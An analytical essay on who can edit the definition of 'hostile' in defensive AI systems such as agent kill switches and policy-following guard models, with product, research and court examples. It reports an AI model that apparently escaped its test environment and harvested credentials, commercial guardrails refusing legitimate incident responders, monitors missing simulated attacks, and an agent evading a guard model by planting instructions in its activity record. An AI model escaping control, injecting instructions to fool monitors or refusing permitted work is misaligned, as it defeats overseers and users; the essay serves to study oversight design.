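# Who Controls the Definition of Hostile Behavior in a Defensive AI System

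## How a defensive AI system decides what to act against

A defensive AI system monitors a network, platform or other territory and acts against whatever it classifies as hostile. It may only alert an administrator, or it may cut off an account, disable a machine or attack one. Companies already sell such systems for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own with access to accounts, data and other software. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a system from the security company CrowdStrike lets a security team terminate a misbehaving agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access.

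All such systems depend on some description of what counts as hostile. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. He was talking about the accuracy and speed of detection, not about who controls the description. Whoever writes or can change the description can direct the system at different targets, such as dissidents or business competitors. In an extreme case, they could use it to support an AI-assisted coup.

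### Observation, definition, capability

A defensive AI system has three parts. The observation part collects records of behavior, such as network requests or the commands an agent runs. The trigger definition determines which of those records count as hostile. It may be a rule, a list of names, a numerical threshold, a trained model or policy text. If it is policy text, a model can reread it for each decision, and such a model is called a policy-conditioned classifier. The defensive capability is what the system can then do to a target.

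Commercial products sometimes keep these parts separate. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, product documentation from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, describes two "policies" that an administrator attaches to the gateway through which agents reach an AI model. One monitors the traffic and flags risky behavior. The administrator picks the kinds of behavior from a menu with three built-in entries (leaks of personal data, agents gaining privileges they should not have, and malicious instructions planted in a model's input) or chooses "Custom" and writes a detection prompt. A custom rule does nothing without that prompt, and if there are no rules, the policy forwards every request and detects nothing. The other policy, the kill switch, blocks any agent whose identifier exactly matches one on a list, without testing for misconduct.

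A little notation makes the consequence easier to see. Let D be the trigger definition, and let D(x) be its verdict on an agent, person or machine x that the system can observe. The set of targets is then

T(D) = { x : D(x) = hostile }

and the system applies its capability, C, to every member of that set. Suppose an editor replaces D with D′. The new set of targets is T(D′). Anything in T(D′) but outside T(D) has become a target through the edit, and anything in T(D) but outside T(D′) has escaped. C appears nowhere in the expression. The editor has written no new attack code and bought no new equipment, and an inspector who examined only the capability before and after would find no difference. Turning a capability on new targets in this way, by changing the definition and leaving the capability as it was, is redirection.

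### The credential agent

A hypothetical company runs an online marketplace that thousands of outside software agents log in to with access tokens. As the operator, the company installs a defensive agent that can revoke any token. The defensive agent's trigger definition covers software agents that "seek credentials they were not issued".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure, which hosts AI models and datasets, then harvested cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the intruder was an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment, and no human directed the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*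 attributes most of the damage after the initial break-in to exposed service credentials. Hugging Face's response included revoking and replacing the affected credentials and tokens, which is close to what the hypothetical agent does.

The operator now adds "or collect data at scale without consent" to the definition. The addition reads like a privacy protection, and many people would support it. But it also covers two tools that don't access anyone else's credentials: a rival's price-comparison bot, which reads thousands of listings a day, and a rights group's research tool, which gathers advertisements to look for discrimination.

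| Software agent on the marketplace | Verdict under D | Verdict under D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder hunting for other agents' passwords | hostile | hostile |
| Rival's price-comparison bot | not hostile | hostile |
| Rights group's research tool | not hostile | hostile |
| Operator's own analytics agent, working under terms that users accepted at sign-up | not hostile | not hostile |

The operator's own agent, in the last row, may collect more data than the bot and the research tool combined, but the operator wrote the terms of service and counts acceptance of them as consent. The new clause also sets no threshold for "at scale." Whoever applies it has to decide how much collection is too much and whose consent counts, and could answer both questions in whatever way suits them.

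The pairing of the two clauses is plausible. Salesforce tells developers that agents should use credentials "assigned specifically to them", and the next heading in the same rules is data minimization. Both are ordinary good practice. An edit can also remove targets. If the operator exempts "agents of approved partners", the system no longer acts against a partner's agent that steals credentials.

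### Why behavior does not settle hostility

Even with a precise definition of hostile acts, a defensive system may still need to judge who is acting, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. When the company's staff set out to analyze the intruder's log of more than 17,000 recorded events, they first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff finished the work on their own machines with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download.

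In *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, an opinion piece on the incident, Milner and Weinberger argue that the same command can be legitimate or hostile depending on who issues it, which system that person controls and what authority they have. They also concede that no single signal proves legitimate intent and that a system should not take claims of authorization at face value.

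The definition D operates on a record of x, written o(x), rather than on x itself. If an attacker x and an incident responder y leave the same record, so that o(x) = o(y), every possible definition classifies them the same way. More training data or more careful wording cannot separate them. The only remedy is a richer record that includes identity, ownership of the system and permission. The definition must then specify whose permission counts, which is a judgment about legitimacy.

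Whether an act is hostile can depend on the owner's consent, even when the act looks hostile whoever commits it. Hospitals encrypt their own files every day, but encrypting a hospital's files and demanding payment is an attack because the owner did not agree to it. The narrow version of the credential rule also depends on the operator's authorization, since "not issued" means not issued by the operator or by someone the operator recognizes. The operator can therefore make the rule apply to an agent without changing the rule's wording, by declining to renew the agent's credentials and waiting for it to try again.

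Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2025 RAND, an American policy research organization, ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials advising the president. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital systems worldwide.

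In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack from China would be an act of war and would require moves to preempt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack would call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, even though the deaths and damaged systems were the same in each case. A role-play with a dozen or so people is weak evidence of what a real government would do, but in this one experienced officials and analysts could not determine from the observed damage whom to act against.

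The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They named hardening critical infrastructure, isolating compromised data centers, and plans to neutralize "potentially dangerous" robots, drones and vehicles. Defenders can harden infrastructure without deciding who or what the enemy is, but to neutralize dangerous robots, someone must decide which ones are dangerous.

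### From routine security to a hunter-killer AI

Existing products differ in how much they rely on a definition to decide when to act. Okta, which manages logins and access for companies, has a kill switch with no automatic trigger, so an administrator must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. The tool in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* automatically detects triggers that keep launching an agent on the same records and can disable a trigger that passes a threshold. Its definition concerns wasted runs, which few people would consider a political judgment.

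OpenAI's new procedure falls somewhere between these. An AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which case a shutdown would depend only on the system's definition of a severe issue, with no human review.

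At the far end is a tool that exists only as a proposal. In every run of the RAND exercise the players wanted some means of counterattacking the rogue AI, and they suggested that the government draw up rules of engagement for such threats. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what a counterattack might involve. Alongside nuclear electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown, he discusses a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from system to system, find the rogue AI and eradicate it. It would need at least three things:

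- offensive cyber capabilities advanced enough to establish itself on new systems and run there;
- enough power to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptive opponent with large computing resources;
- human control, or effective alignment with humans.

Vermeer doubts that the tool can be both controllable and strong enough to win. Guardrails might leave it too weak, although dedicated data centers could make up some of the difference. He calls such tools "highly speculative".

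None of the three requirements covers how a hunter-killer AI would recognize its target. The first is a general ability to break into computers, so a tool that met it could presumably break into a newspaper's servers too. The third requires human control but doesn't specify which humans. In two runs of the exercise, players raised security and civil rights concerns about a much milder measure, building shutdown switches into networked products.

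### The argument in premises

The worry about redirection can be set out as a short argument.

1. The defensive capability works on any target, hostile or not.
2. Only the trigger definition keeps it off targets that are not hostile.
3. Some person or body can edit the definition in force.
4. Therefore that person or body can redirect the capability.

Premise 1 is false for defenses that address a single threat. Hugging Face closed the two code-execution paths through which the intruder had entered, and those repairs cannot be used against a dissident. The premise is also false where a capability has limited reach. MuleSoft's kill switch blocks an agent only at gateways where an administrator has applied the policy, so the agent keeps whatever access it has elsewhere. The switch is still powerful within that reach, since MuleSoft advertises that an operator can halt a single request, a session,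 an agent or, in an emergency, an entire customer account. The premise is best read as "any target within reach", and the danger grows with the reach. The credential agent's reach is one marketplace, while a hunter-killer AI's could be most of the world's networked computers.

Premise 2 fails if something else stands between the verdict and the action, such as a court order, a refusal by the AI itself or a person who must approve each case. In MuleSoft, a user must review the flag and confirm the action before an agent is quarantined, an administrator can reverse the quarantine, and the audit log records who did it. These safeguards protect against mistakes, but much less well against a bad definition. If the marketplace's defensive agent flags the rights group's tool under D′, the flag is correct because the tool did collect data at scale without consent. A reviewer who checks the flag against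 the rule will therefore confirm it. To stop the redirection, the reviewer would need the authority to object to the rule itself.

Premise 3 would be false if nobody could change the definition, but the definition would then become outdated as attackers changed their methods. A more realistic way to make the premise false for any individual is to divide edit rights so that no one can make a change alone. The premise would still hold for any group that can make a change together, so the conclusion would apply to that group.

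Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow unless the editor also has a definition that picks out the intended victims from what the system observes, and a detector that applies it reliably. Detectors are often poor. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An editor who can describe the victims only in general terms may miss many of them and hit bystanders. This problem does not arise when the definition accepts names. MuleSoft's kill switch has an optional field, "Killed Agent IDs", where an administrator can enter the identifiers of agents to block, with no detected misconduct required. MuleSoft advises leaving it empty in normal operation.

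## Where the definition is stored and how easily it can be changed

Blocking a victim by name, as MuleSoft's kill switch allows, takes almost no work. Redirecting a defensive system usually takes more, and how much more depends on whether its definition of hostile behavior is a list, a trained classifier or policy text.

### Lists of known items

A list catches anything that matches an entry somebody has already chosen, such as an agent identifier, web address, banned word or file. Adding or deleting an entry takes seconds and requires no technical skill.

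The editor has to know whom to name, though, and a victim who registers under a new identifier escapes until somebody adds it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, compares the keyword filters and file matching of early content moderation to a "find and replace" tool. Users got around those filters with minor alterations.

How much the record of an edit reveals depends on whether a reader can tell what the new entry refers to. If the entry is a plain identifier, anyone who opens the log can see the target. Many lists instead hold fingerprints, which are short strings of numbers computed from files, and a reader can't tell what a file contains by looking at its fingerprint. Services that search for known images of child sexual abuse use such lists because nobody can publish the images themselves.

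Princeton researchers Kulshrestha and Mayer built a prototype that let a messaging service detect known abuse images inside encrypted messages without reading the other messages. They then warned against their own design in *We built a system like Apple's to flag child sexual abuse material* (2021). Nothing in the design restricted it to abuse images, so a service could swap in any database of content. Users would not notice, because the cryptography that hid their messages from the service also hid the database from them. The warning rests on what the design permits, since nobody had abused the prototype in this way.

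*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines systems that scan files on the user's own phone or computer. A curator selects the material to be detected and computes its fingerprints. The company behind the device or app packages the fingerprints into a list and sends it to devices, where software compares the user's files with it. Updates follow the same route, so an edit takes effect when devices next download the list, and somebody could slip in an entry at either the curator or the company. The device can confirm that an update came from the company, but not what the fingerprints depict. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions keep such a system from expanding from abuse images to other material that interests governments. If the company chooses to publish them, cryptographic proofs can establish some facts about a hidden list.

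### Trained classifiers and thresholds

A trained classifier can detect hostile behavior that nobody has listed. It computes a score s(x) for each case x, and the system treats x as hostile when s(x) is at or above a threshold t. An editor can separately change the threshold and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and used to compute the score.

Changing the threshold means replacing one number in a settings file, which takes seconds. If the system logs its settings, the log will contain both the old and new values. Lowering the threshold flags more cases but doesn't change how cases are ranked, so the editor can't use it to single out a group that scores low.

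To single out such a group, the editor must change the weights, which is slower. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers of a traditional safety classifier write a policy, collect thousands of examples and label each one as safe or unsafe under that policy. The classifier learns from the labels and "never actually sees the safety policy". If the policy changes, the developers must retrain the classifier. To make the marketplace's classifier treat price-comparison bots as hostile, the operator would need people to label many records of such bots "hostile" and engineers to retrain and test the model. Palla and colleagues note that when a company revises its guidelines, relabeling the old examples is often impractical. A classifier can therefore keep applying the old policy after the company has changed it.

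The slowness gives some protection. Annotators told to label a rights group's research as an attack may object or tell a journalist. But developers increasingly give this work to other models. For *SingGuard*, a project at the Chinese company Ant Group, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) had several open-weight models label unlabeled and difficult examples, then kept the examples on which the models agreed. The combined labels matched human ones more than 90% of the time on an internal test set. Someone editing the definition with similar tools could retrain a classifier with far fewer people knowing.

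An auditor can learn what the editor did from the labeled examples and training records, if anyone keeps them. The weights are much less informative, because comparing two versions reveals many changed numbers, none of which recognizably stands for "rights group." The auditor has to run test cases through both versions, and will discover the redirection only if the tests happen to include the victims.

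### Policy text read at run time

A policy-conditioned classifier can be given a new definition without retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The developer who deploys the model decides what the policy covers. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to screen out reviews that are likely fake.

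OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says to put the policy in the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the content, so developers can change a definition by editing text. The policy should contain instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few borderline examples. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of English, works best. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. Developers can update the policy "instantly", and they can test alternative definitions on live traffic by applying one version to some cases and another to the rest. During such a test, whether the system treats someone as hostile may depend on which version it applies.

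For the credential agent, the edit is the seven words "or collect data at scale without consent". Anyone who writes clear English can make it. Changes are also easier to read in a written policy than in any other form, because a reader can compare the two versions and see exactly what changed, provided somebody saved the old one. Retraining a classifier produces a new model file, but editing a policy leaves the model's files unchanged.

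Frequent edits are also part of normal use. OpenAI says that its internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets it update policies in live products faster than it could by retraining. The company often starts a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. An abusive edit to such a system would be one of many edits, most of them legitimate.

SingGuard, which judges images as well as text, states the arrangement as a formula:

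f_θ(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the case, P is the policy in force, a list of rules r₁ to rₙ, and θ stands for the model's weights. The output y is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", which the earlier notation calls D(x). The output z is an optional written explanation, and c is the title of the rule that the case broke. Replacing P with P′ changes D to D′ while θ stays the same. The formula contains no test of whether a rule is legitimate. Bai and colleagues say that the model must enforce newly added rules and may label a danger safe if no active rule covers it. SingGuard comes with a default policy of more than 80 kinds of risk, including politically sensitive content. An operator who adopts this policy unchanged accepts Ant Group's view of which risks it should include.

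A model given a new policy may not apply it. Models trained on fixed categories learn to associate certain content with certain verdicts, and may keep giving those verdicts when a new rule contradicts them. To correct this, Bai and colleagues took existing examples, edited the rules around them, and relabeled the examples under the edited policy. They broadened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption, changed what evidence or intent it required, or altered its priority. An example could change from unsafe to safe when they narrowed the rule it had broken, or the reverse when they widened a rule to cover it. They also wrote rules outside the original categories, such as limits on certain kinds of legal or financial advice.

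The model writes a quick verdict before its reasoning, and the reasoning could end up defending that verdict instead of checking the policy. In a further stage of training, the team rewarded correct final answers and excluded the first word from the training update, so that the model would be more likely to reverse its first verdict. The whole training process has a commercial purpose, since different products and countries need different rules. But it holds the case fixed, changes the rule and requires a new verdict, as redirection does.

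### How well models follow a changed policy

Bai and colleagues tested the result on 2,000 examples, 500 for each way a policy change could affect the verdict. The comparison below is with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size.

| Correct outcome after the policy change | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content stays unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe content stays safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
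| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average accuracy | 64.65% | 74.15% |

The last of the four cases matters most for redirection, where the editor wants a rule to catch something the system previously let through. SingGuard caught 285 of 500 such examples, against 190 for the general model. It did slightly worse in both cases where the right answer was "safe", so some of its improvement may come from flagging more readily, although the losses are much smaller than the gains. The same team built the model and the test, and much of the material is synthetic.

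Other projects report higher and lower figures, but they measure different things. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules, such as "Do not discuss religion" and "Do not give discounts". Its test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and some of the policies forbid things that ordinary safety rules allow or permit things that such rules often flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. The larger DynaGuard model scored 73.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. LlamaGuard3, an older model that was built around fixed categories but accepts custom ones, scored 13.1.

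The closest match to the credential agent is a system that judges software agents by their actions. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of what agents did, including the requests they received, the tools they used and the results. For some examples, the researchers changed the permissions, conditions or exceptions in the policy but not the record. In one illustration, an agent sends the same material in the same way under two policies and receives opposite verdicts.

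The 4-billion-parameter model that came with the AdaptiveSafety dataset gave the right verdict on 89.30% of 1,000 test records from that dataset, but on only 71.82% of DynaBench, the test that came with DynaGuard. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.10% on AdaptiveSafety and 80.11% on DynaBench. Each model did better on its own test, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model will handle an operator's own rules. GPT-5.2, a general model with no special training for the task, beat both on DynaBench with 83.06%, so whoever edits the definition may not need a specialist model.

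*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. It provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and tests whether models can identify every rule the conversation broke, typically five to seven. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. At the middle level, exceptions and conditions make them depend on one another. At the hardest level, the policies use invented concepts that the model must learn from the text. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. OpenAI's larger safeguard model did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases.

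These scores understate how useful models are to an abusive editor. They count only exact matches. A model that finds five of six broken rules gets no credit, but in a defensive system one broken rule may be enough to trigger the capability. The seven-word clause about collecting data is also much closer to the easiest level than to the hardest.

### Better policy-following and easier redirection

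Better policy-following seems to make redirection easier. An editor who can name every victim needs only a list, but one who wants to target people by description, such as everyone who gathers evidence about discrimination, needs a model that applies the description correctly. An improvement like SingGuard's, from 190 to 285 correct flags, would help this editor.

The gain is smaller where the system checks the same target many times. If each check catches the target with probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n checks is

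1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of catching the target in a single check is 0.38, five independent checks catch it about 91% of the time. If the chance is 0.57, they catch it about 99% of the time. A research tool that visits the marketplace every day would have little chance of avoiding detection by either model. Assuming independence favors the weaker model, because a model that misreads a tool's behavior once may well misread it the same way every time. Even so, a low detection rate on single cases gives little protection to someone who has to return repeatedly.

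A weak model's mistakes affect bystanders as well as the editor's plans. Based on the precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report, DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged about 220 of the 500 compliant records in AdaptiveSafety, while their own 4-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged about 20. The comparison puts DynaGuard at a disadvantage because its developers built it for conversations rather than agent records. But it shows that a model that follows policies poorly can flag many bystanders, and a rights group that the editor targets can't rely on such a model to miss it.

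Good policy-following should also help people who write protections into a definition, because a rule such as "research in the public interest is never hostile" works only if the model applies it. SingGuard's results give limited support for this, since the model became much better at enforcing new prohibitions but no better at allowing what the policy no longer forbade. Among the more complex policies in *SafePyramid*, exceptions caused most of the errors for most models, and a common mistake was to apply an exception where it didn't belong. For example, if the marketplace exempts "agents of approved partners", a model might exempt agents that merely resemble them.

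The best argument against keeping models bad at following policies is that it makes them harder to audit. Zhang and colleagues point out that written policies make the criteria open to inspection in a way that broad risk categories do not. A lawyer, journalist or board member can read "collect data at scale without consent" and ask what it covers, but they can't read a file of weights. The text is useful to them only as far as the model follows it. If the model mostly follows habits from its training, an auditor can approve a harmless policy while the system applies different criteria.

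A model's explanations are a less reliable record than the policy. OpenAI recommends asking gpt-oss-safeguard to cite the rules behind each verdict, which gives an auditor a starting point. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can include policy language that nobody supplied. In SingGuard's final stage of training, 80% of the reward depended on the verdict and only 20% on naming the correct rule. AdaGuard's reward did not measure whether the explanation was factually correct.

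So the inference holds for an editor who must describe the victims. This kind of editor is probably more dangerous, because a description can cover people the editor has never heard of. Making models worse at following policies is still a bad defense. It would reduce the editor's precision, but it would also weaken written protections and make the readable text a less accurate guide to what the system does.

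### Changed verdicts under unchanged text

Even a model that follows policies well can give different verdicts when a policy's wording or format changes but its meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this with 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. Moderators had labeled each request as acceptable or as a violation of a particular category, such as hate or self-harm. GPT-4o-mini classified the requests five times under each of several versions of the same policy. One version changed the punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, one was shorter, one was wordier, and one was written for human annotators.

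The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy version was the least. The repunctuated and shortened versions had almost the same average score, 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference well within chance. But they led to different verdicts on some of the same texts, and their accuracy differed from category to category. Putting the policy into XML, YAML or JSON, which are standard data formats, also changed accuracy. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

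An editor could exploit this by trying several wordings with the same meaning and overall accuracy on the intended victims, then keeping the one that flags the most of them. A reviewer who compared the wordings and tested their average accuracy would find only a change of punctuation. Palla and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest that it could work. They also note that documenting every minor change to a prompt is a burden, but leaving changes out makes it hard to see how enforcement has shifted. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of each change to the wording or format and the reason for it.

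How a system presents the rules also affects how accurately a model applies them. Zhang and colleagues first gave OpenAI's larger safeguard model the whole policy at once, then asked about one rule at a time with the relevant context already organized. At the middle level of difficulty, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, with the same model and the same rules. GPT-5.5, working from the whole policy, also did better when it had more room to reason, especially on the hardest policies. In a live system, an engineer might adjust either setting to save money without thinking of it as a change to the definition of hostile behavior.

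Adding a rule can affect verdicts under existing rules. OpenAI reports small but meaningful losses of accuracy as developers put more policies into the same prompt. The content being judged can also affect the verdict, because it enters the model as text alongside the policy. In one OpenAI test, a user's message was written to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, for which it does not recommend the models, but an agent might still avoid being judged hostile by leaving similar instructions in its own activity record.

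Many systems also combine forms. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to decide which content its reasoning model should examine. If g(x) is the fast classifier's score and t its threshold, the set of targets becomes

T = { x : g(x) ≥ t and f_θ(x, P) = unsafe }

Changing only P doesn't affect anything that the fast classifier holds back. If that classifier looks for stolen credentials, the new clause about data collection may never be applied to the rights group's tool. To redirect such a system, the editor may also have to change a threshold or retrain a classifier, which takes more time and probably more people. Someone reading the policy text also sees only part of the definition.

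The model itself is part of the definition, and the part that a reader of the policy is most likely to overlook. Given the same policies on the middle level of *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of violations in 35.3% of cases and Grok-4.3 in 19.3%. An operator who replaces the model, or accepts a supplier's routine update, can change who counts as hostile without editing the policy. Whoever chooses the model and its settings therefore also has edit rights, the practical ability to change the definition in force.

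## Who can change the definition, and what happens when they have a rival

Edit rights in this practical sense rarely belong to the operator alone. Five kinds of party can hold them: the developer of the capability, the curator, the operator, a government that can compel any of those three, and an outsider who corrupts the information that goes into the definition.

### Five holders of edit rights

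The developer builds the defensive software and often the model that applies the definition. It can change verdicts for every operator that uses the product with one update, and only operators that rerun old test cases would notice. The developer has the most to gain from changing the definition if it competes with some of the people or programs its product judges, or wants the goodwill of a government that dislikes them. It has less power over open-weight models, because it can't alter a copy that an operator has already downloaded.

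A curator can add or remove entries for every operator that subscribes to its list. Operators can inspect readable entries, but if the list holds fingerprints, the victim of a mistaken entry may be the first to notice it. Some curators are charities or public agencies with no commercial stake in an entry, though they may want the list to cover more than operators agreed to. Others sell security products and can put a competitor's product on the list.

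The operator can reword the policy, move the threshold, add exemptions, and choose a different model or curator. Staff who can read the settings would see the edit, but the people cut off by it would usually not see the rule that affected them. The operator often stands to gain most directly from a change, since its critics and competitors may be among the people and agents it monitors. Sometimes one employee has enough access to change a system for the whole company, as when someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorization in 2025.

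A government without access to the system may still be able to change the definition by ordering one of these parties to edit it. The company that receives the order would know, but a secrecy rule could stop it from telling anyone. The government could then act against dissidents or foreign companies through a system that appears to belong to someone else. The legal limits on such orders vary by country.

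An outsider can change only the data the definition relies on, such as user reports, shared lists or training examples. If false data causes a wrong verdict, the operator may notice the error but blame its own software. The outsider can gain from harm to the target or from embarrassing the defender that acted on the false data.

On the hypothetical marketplace, each of the five could turn the credential agent against the price-comparison bot or the research tool:

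| Holder | Edit it could make alone | Who would notice | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the defensive agent | Ships a model that treats fast page reading as a search for credentials | An operator that reruns old tests | Fewer competitors, if it also sells a shopping agent |
| Curator of a shared list of hostile agents | Adds the price bot's identifier | The bot's owner, and any operator that reads the entries | Business from the bot's competitors |
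| Operator | Adds "or collect data at scale without consent" | Staff who read the policy, and the owners of both tools | Customers who can't easily compare prices, and no findings of discrimination |
| Government | Orders the operator to list the research tool | The operator, perhaps under a duty of secrecy | Less scrutiny of advertisers it favors |
| Outsider | Files false reports that the price bot steals passwords | The bot's owner, after losing access | The bot's customers |

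One party can hold several of these roles. If the marketplace built the agent and wrote every entry itself, it would be the developer, curator and operator, and no separate company could catch a bad edit.

### Malwarebytes blocks a competitor

Antivirus companies decide which programs count as threats, even when a competitor makes the program. Enigma Software Group and Malwarebytes both sell software that finds and removes malicious programs, or malware. Judge Schroeder (2019), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, recounts that neither company flagged the other's products in their first eight years as competitors.

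That changed when Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", a category for software that users may not want even if it isn't malware. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, which summarizes Enigma's allegations, dates the revision to October 5, 2016. Malwarebytes' products then began quarantining two Enigma programs, SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2, and this prevented the programs from running. Enigma sued two days after the revision.

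Judge Patrick Bumatay later quoted the eight new criteria in his dissent from Judge Clifton's 2023 opinion in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*. Some described fairly specific conduct, such as deceptive advertising or making a program difficult to uninstall. Others were much looser, including "diminishes user experience" and "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community". Malwarebytes said it would use its judgment to list some programs that did not neatly fit the criteria, and that it could change the criteria without notice. It also admitted that it sometimes made mistakes and gave an email address for reconsideration requests.

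Malwarebytes said it tightened its criteria because developers of unwanted software were finding ways around the old ones. It considered Enigma's programs "scareware", which it defined as software that uses alarming graphics to report harmless files and browser cookies. Enigma said its products were legitimate and that Malwarebytes was retaliating. Enigma had sued Bleeping Computer, a software review website, and subpoenaed Malwarebytes for evidence in that case. According to Enigma, the website earned commissions from Malwarebytes while telling readers to remove Enigma's products and buy Malwarebytes' instead. If so, Malwarebytes may have paid for some of the bad publicity that its new criteria then counted against Enigma, though no court has found that it did.

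Malwarebytes' purchase of AdwCleaner, another security program, in October 2016 is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations. AdwCleaner did not flag Enigma's products at the time, but according to Enigma it started to after the purchase, although the products had not obviously changed. This fits Enigma's account, but it also fits an ordinary decision by a new owner to apply the same criteria to everything it sells. A better test would be whether Malwarebytes flagged programs with similar behavior from companies that weren't its competitors. There is a little evidence that the criteria reached beyond Enigma, since another company, PC Drivers Headquarters, also sued Malwarebytes over the "potentially unwanted" label.

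The dispute soon gave Malwarebytes a stronger reason to treat Enigma as hostile. In December 2016, Enigma offered customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products so that SpyHunter could run. Malwarebytes responded by blocking all of Enigma's web domains as "malicious", though it later stopped. A security company has good reason to block software that disables its protection, whoever makes it. But Enigma released the installer only after Malwarebytes started blocking its products. When a company blocks software under a disputed definition, the software maker's attempt to get around the block can therefore seem to justify the definition.

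### Immunity for blocking

Malwarebytes defended itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. One provision protects companies that give people the technical means to block material the company or user "considers to be" obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress mainly wanted to help parents block pornography, but the wording lets the company's own opinion determine what counts as objectionable.

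The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already applied this protection to security software in *Zango v. Kaspersky*. Judge Rymer (2009) explained that Zango provided videos, games and other material to people who agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, classified Zango's software as adware and blocked it. According to Sunstein's *Federal Good Samaritan Statute Protects Seller of Software That Blocks Adware*, Zango complained that Kaspersky gave users no option to keep the software, while other antivirus programs let them ignore a warning.

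Kaspersky won immunity. To qualify, it had to provide an "interactive computer service", and the court held that it did, noting that its software regularly connected to a central server for new malware definitions. The same connection that let Kaspersky change the definition on its customers' computers therefore helped protect it from liability for the results. The ruling mattered little to Zango, which had shut down a few months earlier, according to Goldman (2009) in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*.

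Zango and Kaspersky were not competitors, and Zango had waived the argument that its software wasn't objectionable. The court therefore didn't decide whether a company could lose immunity because of its reasons for blocking something. Judge Raymond Fisher warned in a separate opinion that an unlimited reading would let a provider block material for anticompetitive purposes or "merely at its malicious whim". He also raised the possibility of requiring blocking to be consistent with the user's choice, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*.

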